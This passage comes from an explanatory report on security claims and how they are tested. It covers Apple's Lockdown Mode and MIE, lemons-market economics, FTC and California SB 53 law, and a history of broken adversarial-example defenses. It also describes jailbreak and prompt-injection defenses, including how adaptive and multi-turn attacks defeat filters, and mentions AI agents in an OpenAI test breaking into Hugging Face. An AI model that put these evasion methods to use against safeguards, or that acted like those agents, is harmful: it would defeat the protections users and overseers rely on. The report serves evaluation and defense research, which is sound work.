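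In March 2026 an Apple spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the company was "not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attacks" on a device in Lockdown Mode. Mercenary spyware is spyware that private firms sell to governments. MacTrast reported the statement under the headline *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*, an absolute claim that Apple had not made.

Apple's null result is much stronger evidence than Microsoft's. Spyware firms had strong motives and nearly four years to defeat Lockdown Mode, and people outside Apple had looked for successful attacks. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who runs Amnesty International's security lab, said his team had seen none either. In 2023 the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab reported that Lockdown Mode had, for a time, warned some targets during spyware attacks. But good spyware hides its traces, so investigators may have missed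 a successful attack.

In November 2026 the security firm Calif posted a video of an iPhone 18 Pro that it had jailbroken with Lockdown Mode on. Jailbreaking removes Apple's restrictions on what the phone can run. MacRumors' *iPhone Jailbreak Gets Past Lockdown Mode and Survives an Update* (2026) reports that the jailbreak remained after a software update. Calif has not published the method, and the demonstration involved accepting a file sent from nearby, whereas the most feared spyware needs no action from its victim. Apple's March statement still holds because Calif reports its findings to Apple and isn't a spyware seller. But most owners would call this a break, so the claim held only as narrowly worded.

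Apple released its second protection, Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. Many attacks work by making a program read or write memory it should not touch. MIE gives blocks of memory hidden tags, and the processor stops a program that tries to reach a block with the wrong tag. Apple called it "the most significant upgrade to memory safety in the history of consumer operating systems", but conceded that there is "no such thing as perfect security". It also said that attacks would become significantly more expensive to develop, but gave no figure.

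*Apple MIE exploitation challenge* (Dang, 2026) reports that Calif demonstrated the first public bypass of MIE, on a Mac, in May 2026. Calif's specialist team, which had reported 38 flaws to Apple since March, took about five days from discovering the flaws used in the attack to finishing it. Apple has since fixed those flaws. To refute Apple's relative claim, someone would have to show that the same team could not have done it much faster without MIE. Dang says that MIE blocks many classes of flaw and considers attacks on the core of Apple's system among the hardest tests for AI-assisted hacking. Apple's claim about MIE also held only as narrowly worded, and a buyer still doesn't know how much harder MIE makes an attack.

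### Why overclaiming pays

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 why good products can disappear from a market when buyers cannot judge quality. His example was used cars, whose sellers know which ones are bad, or "lemons". Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, applied the argument to security software in 2001.

Suppose half of all password managers are well built and worth $60 a year to a customer, and the other half are worth $20. A customer who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average, $40. If a good one costs $45 a year to provide and a bad one costs $10, the makers of the good ones lose money and leave the market. Customers then learn to expect a bad product and pay only $20, although many would have paid $50 for a good one.

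A slogan doesn't help buyers tell a good product from a bad one, because the maker of a bad product can print "unbreakable" on the box as easily as the maker of a good one. A company that honestly advertises that an expert would need two days to break into its safe can even look worse than a rival that calls its safe unbreakable. However, the evidence that such slogans sell products is weak. A columnist quoted in The Register mentioned reports that many businesses had bought Oracle's database because of its "unbreakable" campaign, but gave no figures.

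Akerlof's theory also assumes that the seller knows the quality of the goods. Ian Grigg, a financial cryptographer, objected in a 2008 essay that security vendors often don't know how good their products are either. Oracle's salespeople could not have listed the flaws that Litchfield was about to find. If Grigg is right, making vendors disclose what they know will not be enough, and somebody must also pay skilled people to attack the product.

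### What bounties and reputations have done

A prize for breaking a product can solve part of the lemons problem, because offering it costs the maker of a bad product more than the maker of a good one. If skilled attackers would break a product 90% of the time, a $250,000 prize costs its maker $225,000 on average. If they would break it only 1% of the time, the average cost is $2,500. Buyers can therefore learn more from a prize than from a slogan, but only if the terms cover the attacks that customers face. Bitfi's terms were so narrow that offering the prize would have cost the maker of a bad product little more than the maker of a good one.

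StrongWebmail claimed that its email service was unhackable and challenged people to get into its chief executive's account. Lance James and two other researchers did so in 2009. Krebs on Security (2015) reports that they received $10,000 and that StrongWebmail never recovered from the stunt.

Criticism alone had some effect on Secure Channels, a California firm that called its encryption unbreakable. It had offered a BMW, and later $50,000, to anyone who could unlock a file, but would not let experts examine its technology. When nobody claimed the prizes, it declared victory. In 2015 the journalist Brian Krebs spent more than an hour on the phone with its managers, none of whom knew Kerckhoffs's principle. Minutes after the call, the company said it would seek independent testing. But its marketing director had not promised to stop saying "unhackable", and suggested "impenetrable" as a less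 controversial alternative.

Oracle kept its slogan after a much more public embarrassment than those of StrongWebmail and Secure Channels. Those two companies sold little except security, while Oracle's customers had many other reasons to buy its database and found it expensive to switch. These cases suggest that a damaged reputation mainly hurts small firms whose main selling point is security, though three companies are too few to prove it.

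Since late 2025, Apple has offered a bounty of up to $2 million for the kind of attack that spyware firms use, with bonuses for getting past Lockdown Mode that can take the total above $5 million. Even that may not attract every seller, because brokers also make large offers. In 2024, the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for ways into an iPhone. Someone who sells to a broker will not tell Apple or the public about the flaw.

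### What US law requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. It treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. Under a policy from the 1980s, a seller must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller lied or that an attacker broke in. Vague boasts that nobody takes literally are exempt, which is one reason a company might prefer to call "unbreakable" a statement of its commitment.

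These rules also cover relative claims. In 2002 the FTC alleged that Microsoft had advertised purchases made through its Passport Wallet as safer than purchases made without it on the same websites, when most customers got the same security either way. In 2015 it accused Oracle of promising that updates would make its Java software "safe and secure" without telling users that older, vulnerable versions could remain on their computers. Both companies settled.

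The FTC later brought three cases that are closer to the claims AI companies now make.

| Company and year | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom, 2020 | Video meetings had end-to-end, 256-bit encryption, so only the participants could read them | Zoom held keys that could have given it access to meetings, and its encryption was weaker than advertised |
| Evolv, 2024 | Its AI-powered scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings | The scanners missed some weapons, including a seven-inch knife later used in a school stabbing, and flagged harmless items |
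| IntelliVision, 2024 | A photo or video could not fool its face-recognition software, which had no racial or gender bias | The company lacked the evidence to support either claim |

All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. None of them paid the FTC a fine. Zoom agreed to run a security program with regular outside assessments, and Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the Zoom settlement, partly because it did nothing for the users Zoom had allegedly misled.

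The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, but breaking a settlement order costs over $50,000 per violation. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's main way of recovering customers' money in court. For a company that has never been caught, the legal risk therefore does little to offset the commercial appeal of an exaggerated claim. Private lawsuits can add to that risk. Zoom, for example, agreed in 2021 to pay $85 million to settle a lawsuit over its privacy and security practices.

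The law is stricter in one respect than this report's scoring rule, which tests a claim's exact words. The FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement gives, so a literally true sentence can still be deceptive. Microsoft's "no known ransomware" claim passes on its exact words, but we don't know whether it would have passed the FTC's test, because nobody asked ordinary laptop buyers what they understood by it.

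### AI companies in 2026

The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation or a finding that either company misled anyone.

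California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November over an incident in July, when AI agents in one of the company's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The break-in is not in doubt, and OpenAI has called it a "warning shot". The court will decide whether the safeguards fell short of what the law requires. A ruling on that allegation would not settle how accurately OpenAI had described its safeguards, because the allegation concerns what the company did.

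California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and may not misstate how well they follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these developers.

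SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through causes such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A false statement about safeguards against biological weapons could therefore break the law, but one about how well a shopping agent resists prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page that the agent wrongly obeys) probably would not. The FTC's ordinary rules would still apply to the shopping agent claim.

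SB 53 exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This should protect a developer that tests a safeguard carefully, reports the results and later turns out to be wrong. A developer would struggle to use the exemption if it found a serious jailbreak in its own tests and published only the favorable results.

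## Defenses against adversarial examples, 2014 to 2026

Most claims to have protected an image classifier, a program that names the object in a picture, come from researchers who aren't selling a product. They usually state what the attacker may change and report a number, and many publish their code. Their record is still poor. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work showed to be ineffective. An impressive result helps a researcher get published, but rivals can check it, so marketing explains much less of the failure here than it does for databases sold as "unbreakable". The claims were wrong mostly because the testing was flawed, which makes the record useful for judging AI safeguards, since some of the same researchers now test those in similar ways.

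### How an attacker follows the gradient

Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to adversarial examples in neural networks at the end of 2013. The changes that make a network misclassify a picture can be too small to see because a picture contains so many numbers. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 1, for the red, green and blue of each pixel.

Take an invented classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and a certain photograph of a cat scores +1.0. The attacker may change each number by up to 0.031, or about 8 brightness steps. Lowering every number that has a positive weight, and raising every number that has a negative one, reduces the score by

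3,072 × 0.02 × 0.031 ≈ 1.9.

The score falls to −0.9 and the answer becomes "dog". If the attacker had raised or lowered each number at random, most of the changes would have canceled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.03. A classifier can therefore handle random noise well and still fail against an attacker whose changes are no larger.

A real neural network has no single weight for each pixel. But an attacker who has the network can calculate how fast its error would grow if each number in the picture rose slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, and it gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

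x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the error at x).

Here ε is the limit, such as 0.031, and "sign" keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and pulling any number that has passed the limit back to it. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes an ordinary network for comparison. That network correctly names 94.78% of unaltered test pictures, but 0.00% when they are attacked with a limit of 8 brightness steps.

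### Defensive distillation

Since attackers need the gradient, one natural defense is to shrink it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way of doing this called defensive distillation, and presented it at a leading security conference in 2016. The last step of a classifier turns a score z for each possible answer into a probability:

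probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

T, the "temperature", is normally 1. A higher T evens out the probabilities, so a network shown a handwritten 7 might give 80% to "7" and 20% to "1". The researchers trained one network at a high temperature, trained a second network of the same design to match the first one's probabilities, and then ran the second network with T set back to 1.

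Distillation reduced an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% against a network for reading digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on small color photographs. The researchers concluded that distilled models were "more suitable for deployment in security sensitive settings".

In July 2016, eight months after the defensive distillation paper first appeared, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reported that small changes to the same attack brought its success rate on digits back up to 96.4%. It also explained why the unmodified attack had failed. A network trained with T = 100 learns to make its scores about 100 times larger, to offset the division by T. When it then runs with T = 1, it is almost completely certain of every answer, and its gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Papernot and colleagues had noticed that distillation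 shrank the gradient by a factor of up to 10³⁰, and took this as the reason the defense worked. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100 before calculating the gradient, which made it usable again.

A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded on every distilled network and every picture tested. Carlini and Wagner also confirmed that all the older attacks failed on distilled networks, so Papernot and colleagues had reported their static test accurately. But the relative claim they based on it, that distillation had made the networks safer, did not hold up.

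### Ten detectors

By 2017 several teams were trying to detect altered pictures and reject them, because classifying them correctly had proved hard. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten of these detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who did not know there was a detector. An attacker who knew how the detector worked could defeat all ten. Against that attacker, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as handwritten digits.

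One of the detectors was a second neural network, trained to tell altered pictures from genuine ones. On pictures of digits, it caught 98% of those altered by an attacker unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function, with "altered" as an extra possible answer, and followed that function's gradient toward the wrong digit. The attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

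Attacks that combined the two networks with the most obvious formula often made a detector look much stronger than it was. An inventor who tried only such an attack and saw it fail would have reported a robust defense in good faith.

### Seven hidden gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed their defenses withstood an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the defenses hid the gradient without removing the underlying weakness. In February 2018, before the conference met, the researchers announced they had broken six of those seven completely and the other partly.

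Some of the seven defenses put the image through a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others added randomness, so the gradient was different each time. The rest repeated a calculation so many times that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large.

Rounding is one defense that an attacker can get around. Suppose a defense rounds every number in the picture to the nearest quarter before the picture reaches the classifier, to try to wipe out small changes. Pixel values of 0.60 and 0.61 both become 0.5, so changing one to the other has no effect on the output. The gradient is therefore zero, and a standard attack has no slope to follow.

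The attacker can leave the rounding out when calculating the gradient. If g is the rounding and f is the classifier, then g(x) is always close to x, so the attacker pretends that g passes every change straight through:

gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, measured at g(x).

Suppose a brighter pixel would increase the classifier's error. In three steps of 0.01, the attacker raises the pixel from 0.60 to 0.63. Its rounded value goes from 0.50 to 0.75, so the classifier receives a change of 0.25 instead of 0.03.

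If pixel values are evenly spread and thresholds are 0.25 apart, a change limited to 0.031 will push only about one value in eight across a threshold. But each value that crosses moves by 0.25, so the average change is still 0.031, the same as without rounding. The score of the invented cat classifier would still fall by about 1.9.

One of the nine papers used rounding as one of five ways of processing a picture before classifying it. The paper reported more than 60% accuracy under attack for the strongest of the five, which also involved randomness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ignored the processing when they calculated the gradient, averaged it over many random draws, and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

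The table compares the inventors' reported results for six of the defenses with the results of the 2018 attacks. The image datasets and the limits on how much an attack could change an image differ from row to row.

| Defense | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the 2018 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (brightness as a row of on/off values), with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
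| Processing the picture first (strongest version) | Over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleans the picture with a second model) | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" reported that its defense kept 80% accuracy against an attack with full access to the model, but only 67% against altered pictures made on a different model. Extra knowledge cannot make an attacker weaker, so the full-access attack must have been flawed. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing, dismissed as "computationally impossible" a stronger attack that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later carried out.

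### Thirteen more defenses

After 2018, most researchers accepted that they had to test their own defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed to break the specific defense being tested. Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defenses that came from leading conferences, but whose inventors had tested them incompletely.

Many inventors tested their defenses by copying the methods of the 2018 paper, although their defenses resisted attack for other reasons. Some attacked only part of the defense or did not adjust the number and size of the attack's steps. One of the 13 defenses kept only the largest signals in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. This made the error jump up and down between almost identical pictures, so the gradient at any one point was little help in finding which way to change the picture. Tramèr and colleagues found the general direction by sampling many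 nearby points. Sampling did not help against defenses with smoother errors, and no single method would have defeated all 13. Even an adaptive attack becomes a static test when people apply it to every new defense without examining how that defense works. Nasr and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the testing of the 12 language-model defenses they attacked.

### Adversarial training

Two of the nine defenses from 2018 did not hide the gradient, and the figures reported for both held up. Both used adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT published the standard version in 2017. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the smallest average error on the training pictures. Madry's group looked for the weights that give the smallest average error after the worst allowed change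 to each picture:

minimize over θ the average of [ the maximum, over all changes δ within ±ε, of error(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where x is a picture and y is its correct label. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, so each training step begins with an attack on the current model. The model then learns from the altered pictures and their correct labels. Madry's group used seven attack steps on color photographs, which made training roughly eight times as expensive.

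They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, with the usual limit of 8 brightness steps. Their model scored about 87% on unaltered pictures and 46% under attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not reduce its accuracy below 47%. AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks from 2020, reduced it to about 44%. The 46% described accuracy under one particular attack, so a lower result under a different attack does not refute it. Even as a forecast for other attacks, it was only about two points too high, so the claim held up.

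The claim by Madry's group held up partly because it was modest. The group left the gradient intact, measured accuracy with a strong attack, and ran every check for hidden gradients that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later recommended. Because the defense was fairly weak, this testing produced a low accuracy figure, which later attackers had little room to reduce. The model still got more than half of the altered pictures wrong, which makes it a poor choice for anything that needs security.

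Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with undefended ones. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the ten most robust models average 93.65%, while the best undefended model reaches 99.5%, so the defended models make about 13 times as many mistakes. Some of the gap comes from differences in design rather than from the defense. Across all 98 CIFAR-10 models defended at this limit, the average gap is 12 points against the best undefended model and 7.6 points against an undefended model of the same or a similar design.

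Adversarial training may not protect against kinds of changes that weren't used in training. When Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to the photographs, three adversarially trained models scored between 22% and 39%, compared with 74% for an ordinary model. They note that adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but a buyer would need to know which kinds matter.

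### Guarantees from random noise

Adversarial training has held up against the attacks tried so far, while randomized smoothing comes with a proof that also covers attacks nobody has thought of. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to every pixel value in many copies of a picture, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out its exact guarantee in 2019.

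Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, no change to the picture smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the final answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squares of the changes to all the numbers. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If p is only 0.8, R falls to 0.42.

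The proof works because a small change to the picture barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies. The share of copies classified as "cat" therefore cannot fall very far, whatever the classifier or attacker.

But the guaranteed changes are small. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen's group correctly classified 49% of test pictures with a guarantee against any change smaller than 0.5. A typical picture for such a model contains about 150,000 numbers, and a change of 0.5 spread evenly across them moves each by a third of one brightness step. Moving every number by 8 steps, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, would be a change of about 12. More noise gives a larger R for the same p, but it also lowers accuracy by making the picture harder to recognize.

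Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network. Cohen's group estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that a guarantee was wrong. The guarantee also means only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. In 2020 Amin Ghiasi, Ali Shafahi and Tom Goldstein changed pictures by more than R, but in ways that people would hardly notice. The smoothed classifier then gave wrong answers with large guarantees.

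The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein built an example in which the standard procedure guaranteed a radius of 1.26, although a change of 0.8 was enough to alter the answer. They also published a corrected procedure. The theorem has held, but as with Spectre and the seL4 operating system, the machine did not quite match its assumptions. Buyers have to check whether R is large enough for the attacks they expect.

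### Checklists, AutoAttack and RobustBench

Since most defenses have no such proof, researchers also needed better ways to tell a strong defense from a weak attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five results that suggest the attack has gone wrong:

- A single large step does better than many small ones.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access.
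- Some pictures survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random changes find errors that following the gradient misses.
- Raising the limit does not raise the attack success rate.

An attacker with no limit on how much they can change a picture could turn every picture plain gray, so a model that still scores well has only made the attack malfunction. A year later, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* provided a longer checklist, under which inventors of defenses should state a threat model, publish their code and trained models, and show how accuracy falls as the limit rises.

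Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also recommended counting a model as fooled on a picture if any of the attacks tried succeeds. Suppose one attack fools a model on the first five of ten pictures and another fools it on the last five. Each attack alone leaves the model with 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both fools it on all ten.

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, automatically tests defenses against adversarial examples. It runs four attacks, three that use the gradient and one that does not, and has no settings that a defense's inventor could choose badly. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points. But because AutoAttack is public, inventors may, deliberately or not, build defenses that stop it but few other attacks.

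*RobustBench*, which began later that year, uses AutoAttack for its rankings but also accepts results from adaptive attacks. To reduce the risk of false results, it only admits models that have a usable gradient, use no randomness and run no search of their own while classifying. These rules would have excluded most of the defenses that were broken in 2018. They may also exclude some good defenses, but they allow RobustBench to rank entries without an expert designing a new attack for each one.

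On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, the robust accuracy of each year's best model rose from 59.53% in 2019 to 65.87% in 2020, 71.07% in 2023, and 73.71% in 2024. The 2024 model was still first in May 2026. It gets about 6% of unaltered pictures wrong and 26% of altered ones.

These figures can still change. Bunzel reports 75.28% for the runner-up, which would put it first, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10%. The lower figure may come from an adaptive attack, since RobustBench is meant to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

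Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the leading model, predicted that robust accuracy on this test would level off at around 90%, based on the effects of larger models and more data. They estimated that people would also score about 90% on the altered pictures, because some of the changes make an object look like something else. If they are right, 100% is the wrong target, but the best model is still about 16 points below human accuracy.

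Progress has been slow even on the narrow problem of classifying tiny images into ten categories, with agreed limits on what the attacker may change. In 2025, Rando, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that this "toy" problem remained largely unsolved after a decade of work.

### AI agents as attackers

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needed its own attack. Five years later Tramèr worked with Carlini and others on a test of whether AI agents could design such attacks. They searched more than 600,000 research papers and found 211 distinct defenses with published code. They could run only 46 of these, some in more than one version, which gave 51 targets. For each target, the agent received the code and 1,000 images, and it succeeded if it cut the model's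 accuracy to less than half its normal level.

In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and beat 11 of the 51 defenses. In 20 of its 40 failures, it could not get the defended model running in a form it could attack. In another nine, it could not obtain a gradient, nearly always because the defense contained a step like rounding. No agent beat any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow. Much of the protection came from messy or outdated code, which would not stop a patient human.

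The published version, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), appeared that July with better results. Claude Opus 4 alone beat 30% of the targets, and several agents together beat 37%. The combined agents beat 87% of the 24 defenses that researchers had rewritten as clear teaching exercises. The researchers may not have run every defense with its best settings, so a success in the test does not prove that the original defense is broken. But current models are much better at programming, so 37% is probably well below what agents can do today.

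The attacks were also cheap. In the March tests, an attempt on one defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. An expert might spend days on the same job, which is one reason many published defenses went without a serious outside attack. At these prices, developers can run such an attack on their own defenses before they publish, and reviewers can ask for the results. *Claudini* (2026), which reports that an AI agent invented stronger attack algorithms for language models, argues that automated attacks of this kind should be the minimum test for any new defense.

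## Published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, 2023 to 2026

Attackers fool language models by changing words, much as they fool image classifiers by changing pixels. A jailbreak is an attack by the user, while a prompt injection is an attack on the user by someone else, who hides instructions for the model. If an agent obeys those instructions, the attacker can use it to do anything it is able to do, such as send email or spend money.

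Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. *StruQ* (2024) compares this to SQL injection. Websites used to paste a visitor's words into a database command, so a visitor could write part of the command. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the data separately. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate instructions from data inside a language model, where the same network interprets both.

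### Four families of defense

The easiest defense is to add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate the user's words from outside text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model still follows it.

Makers can also train the model itself, either to refuse harmful requests or to rank instructions by source. Under an "instruction hierarchy", the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a web page or file. StruQ trains a model to follow instructions in one input and treat a second input only as data.

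Filters, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, check what goes into or comes out of the model. MELON, a more elaborate filter, runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If the agent takes the same actions both times, text from an outside source probably caused them.

The remaining approach is to limit what an agent can do, regardless of what it reads. For example, an agent that only summarizes email does not need permission to send any. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so an attacker cannot remove it by manipulating the model.

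### The twelve defenses

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, released their study in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, in 2026. They tested 12 defenses, all of which relied on prompts, training or filters. For most, they used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles email, calendars and travel bookings. The static test used a standard injection that comes with AgentDojo. In the adaptive attack, another language model wrote an injection and revised it up to 800 times based on the agent's responses.

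The table gives the results for seven of the defenses with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The last column covers only the attacks that succeeded.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
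| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON (filter) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The other five defenses did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, and the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. Jailbreaks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, an automatically optimized prompt, and 100% of the time against a training method called Circuit Breakers. StruQ failed in every case tested, and so did Data Sentinel, a filter that uses a secret phrase to detect tampering.

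Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and let them see the filters' confidence scores, which real attackers might not have. They wanted to know whether a defense could be broken and did not try to measure how much effort it would take, but their figures give some indication. Spotlighting raised the median number of tries from 13 to 14, too little to hinder an attacker. PIGuard raised it to 46, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

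The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show how little a static test can reveal. The static attack never succeeded against the model even with no added defense, so any defense would have earned a perfect score on that test. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defense and 47% of the time with Spotlighting. GPT-5 Mini was more resistant than the other models, but the researchers expect that a larger attack budget would break it too.

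They also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents without knowing which ones had a defense. The participants beat every challenge. Together they succeeded on all 29 scenarios that the automated attack also attempted, while the automated attack succeeded on 69% of them. That comparison favors the participants, since hundreds of people could try each scenario. Three participants attempted all 29 individually. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated attack.

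Most of the participants' attempts failed. Against MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model, but participants still produced 69 working injections. A maker could truthfully report an attack success rate near zero by counting attempts, or 100% by counting scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues blame the original tests, many of which reused fixed lists of attacks that had worked on older models. Others used automated attacks, but with little computing power and without adapting them to the defense. The researchers consider this worse than the testing of image defenses a decade earlier, even though Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had exposed similar mistakes in 2018. Text is also harder to test. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the gradient methods that worked on images are slow and unreliable on text.

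*Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) reported that defenses based on instructions in the prompt consistently failed. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defenses and got past each one more than half the time.

### First attempts and fifteenth attempts

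Even a custom-written attack reveals little about a defense if the attacker gets only one try. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) set Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against each other in 945 contests. The defending model had a job, such as assessing a research paper or handling a password, and the attacking model tried to make it break a rule. On the first attempt, attackers succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 7.9% of the time against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising when the contests stopped.

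The attackers did better when they could learn from their failures. In a follow-up on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers who had the same 15 tries without that history won none. The defending models were easier targets because they started afresh each time. In another follow-up, letting the defender remember the conversation cut the attackers' success rate from 57% to 31%.

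Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attack sequences, which worked again 67% of the time against the same model but only 12% of the time against a different one. This suggests why static tests make new models look more secure than they are, since the attacks in those tests were usually developed against older ones.

The same study also tested adding a paragraph to the prompt that told the models to trust their original task over later text that contradicted it. Successful attacks fell from 13 out of 45 to none in the paper-assessment scenario but stayed at 18 out of 45 in the password scenario. A prompt can fix a particular weakness, but only if somebody already knows about it.

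Until recently, people were better attackers than automated methods. Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced testers attack four defenses in 2024, with up to half an hour for each attempt. The testers succeeded on between 52% and 88% of the forbidden requests, and a successful attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average. On the three defenses that could also be attacked automatically, six automated methods combined succeeded on between 8% and 68%. The researchers urge caution about this comparison because the testers could hold a conversation and most of the automated methods could not.

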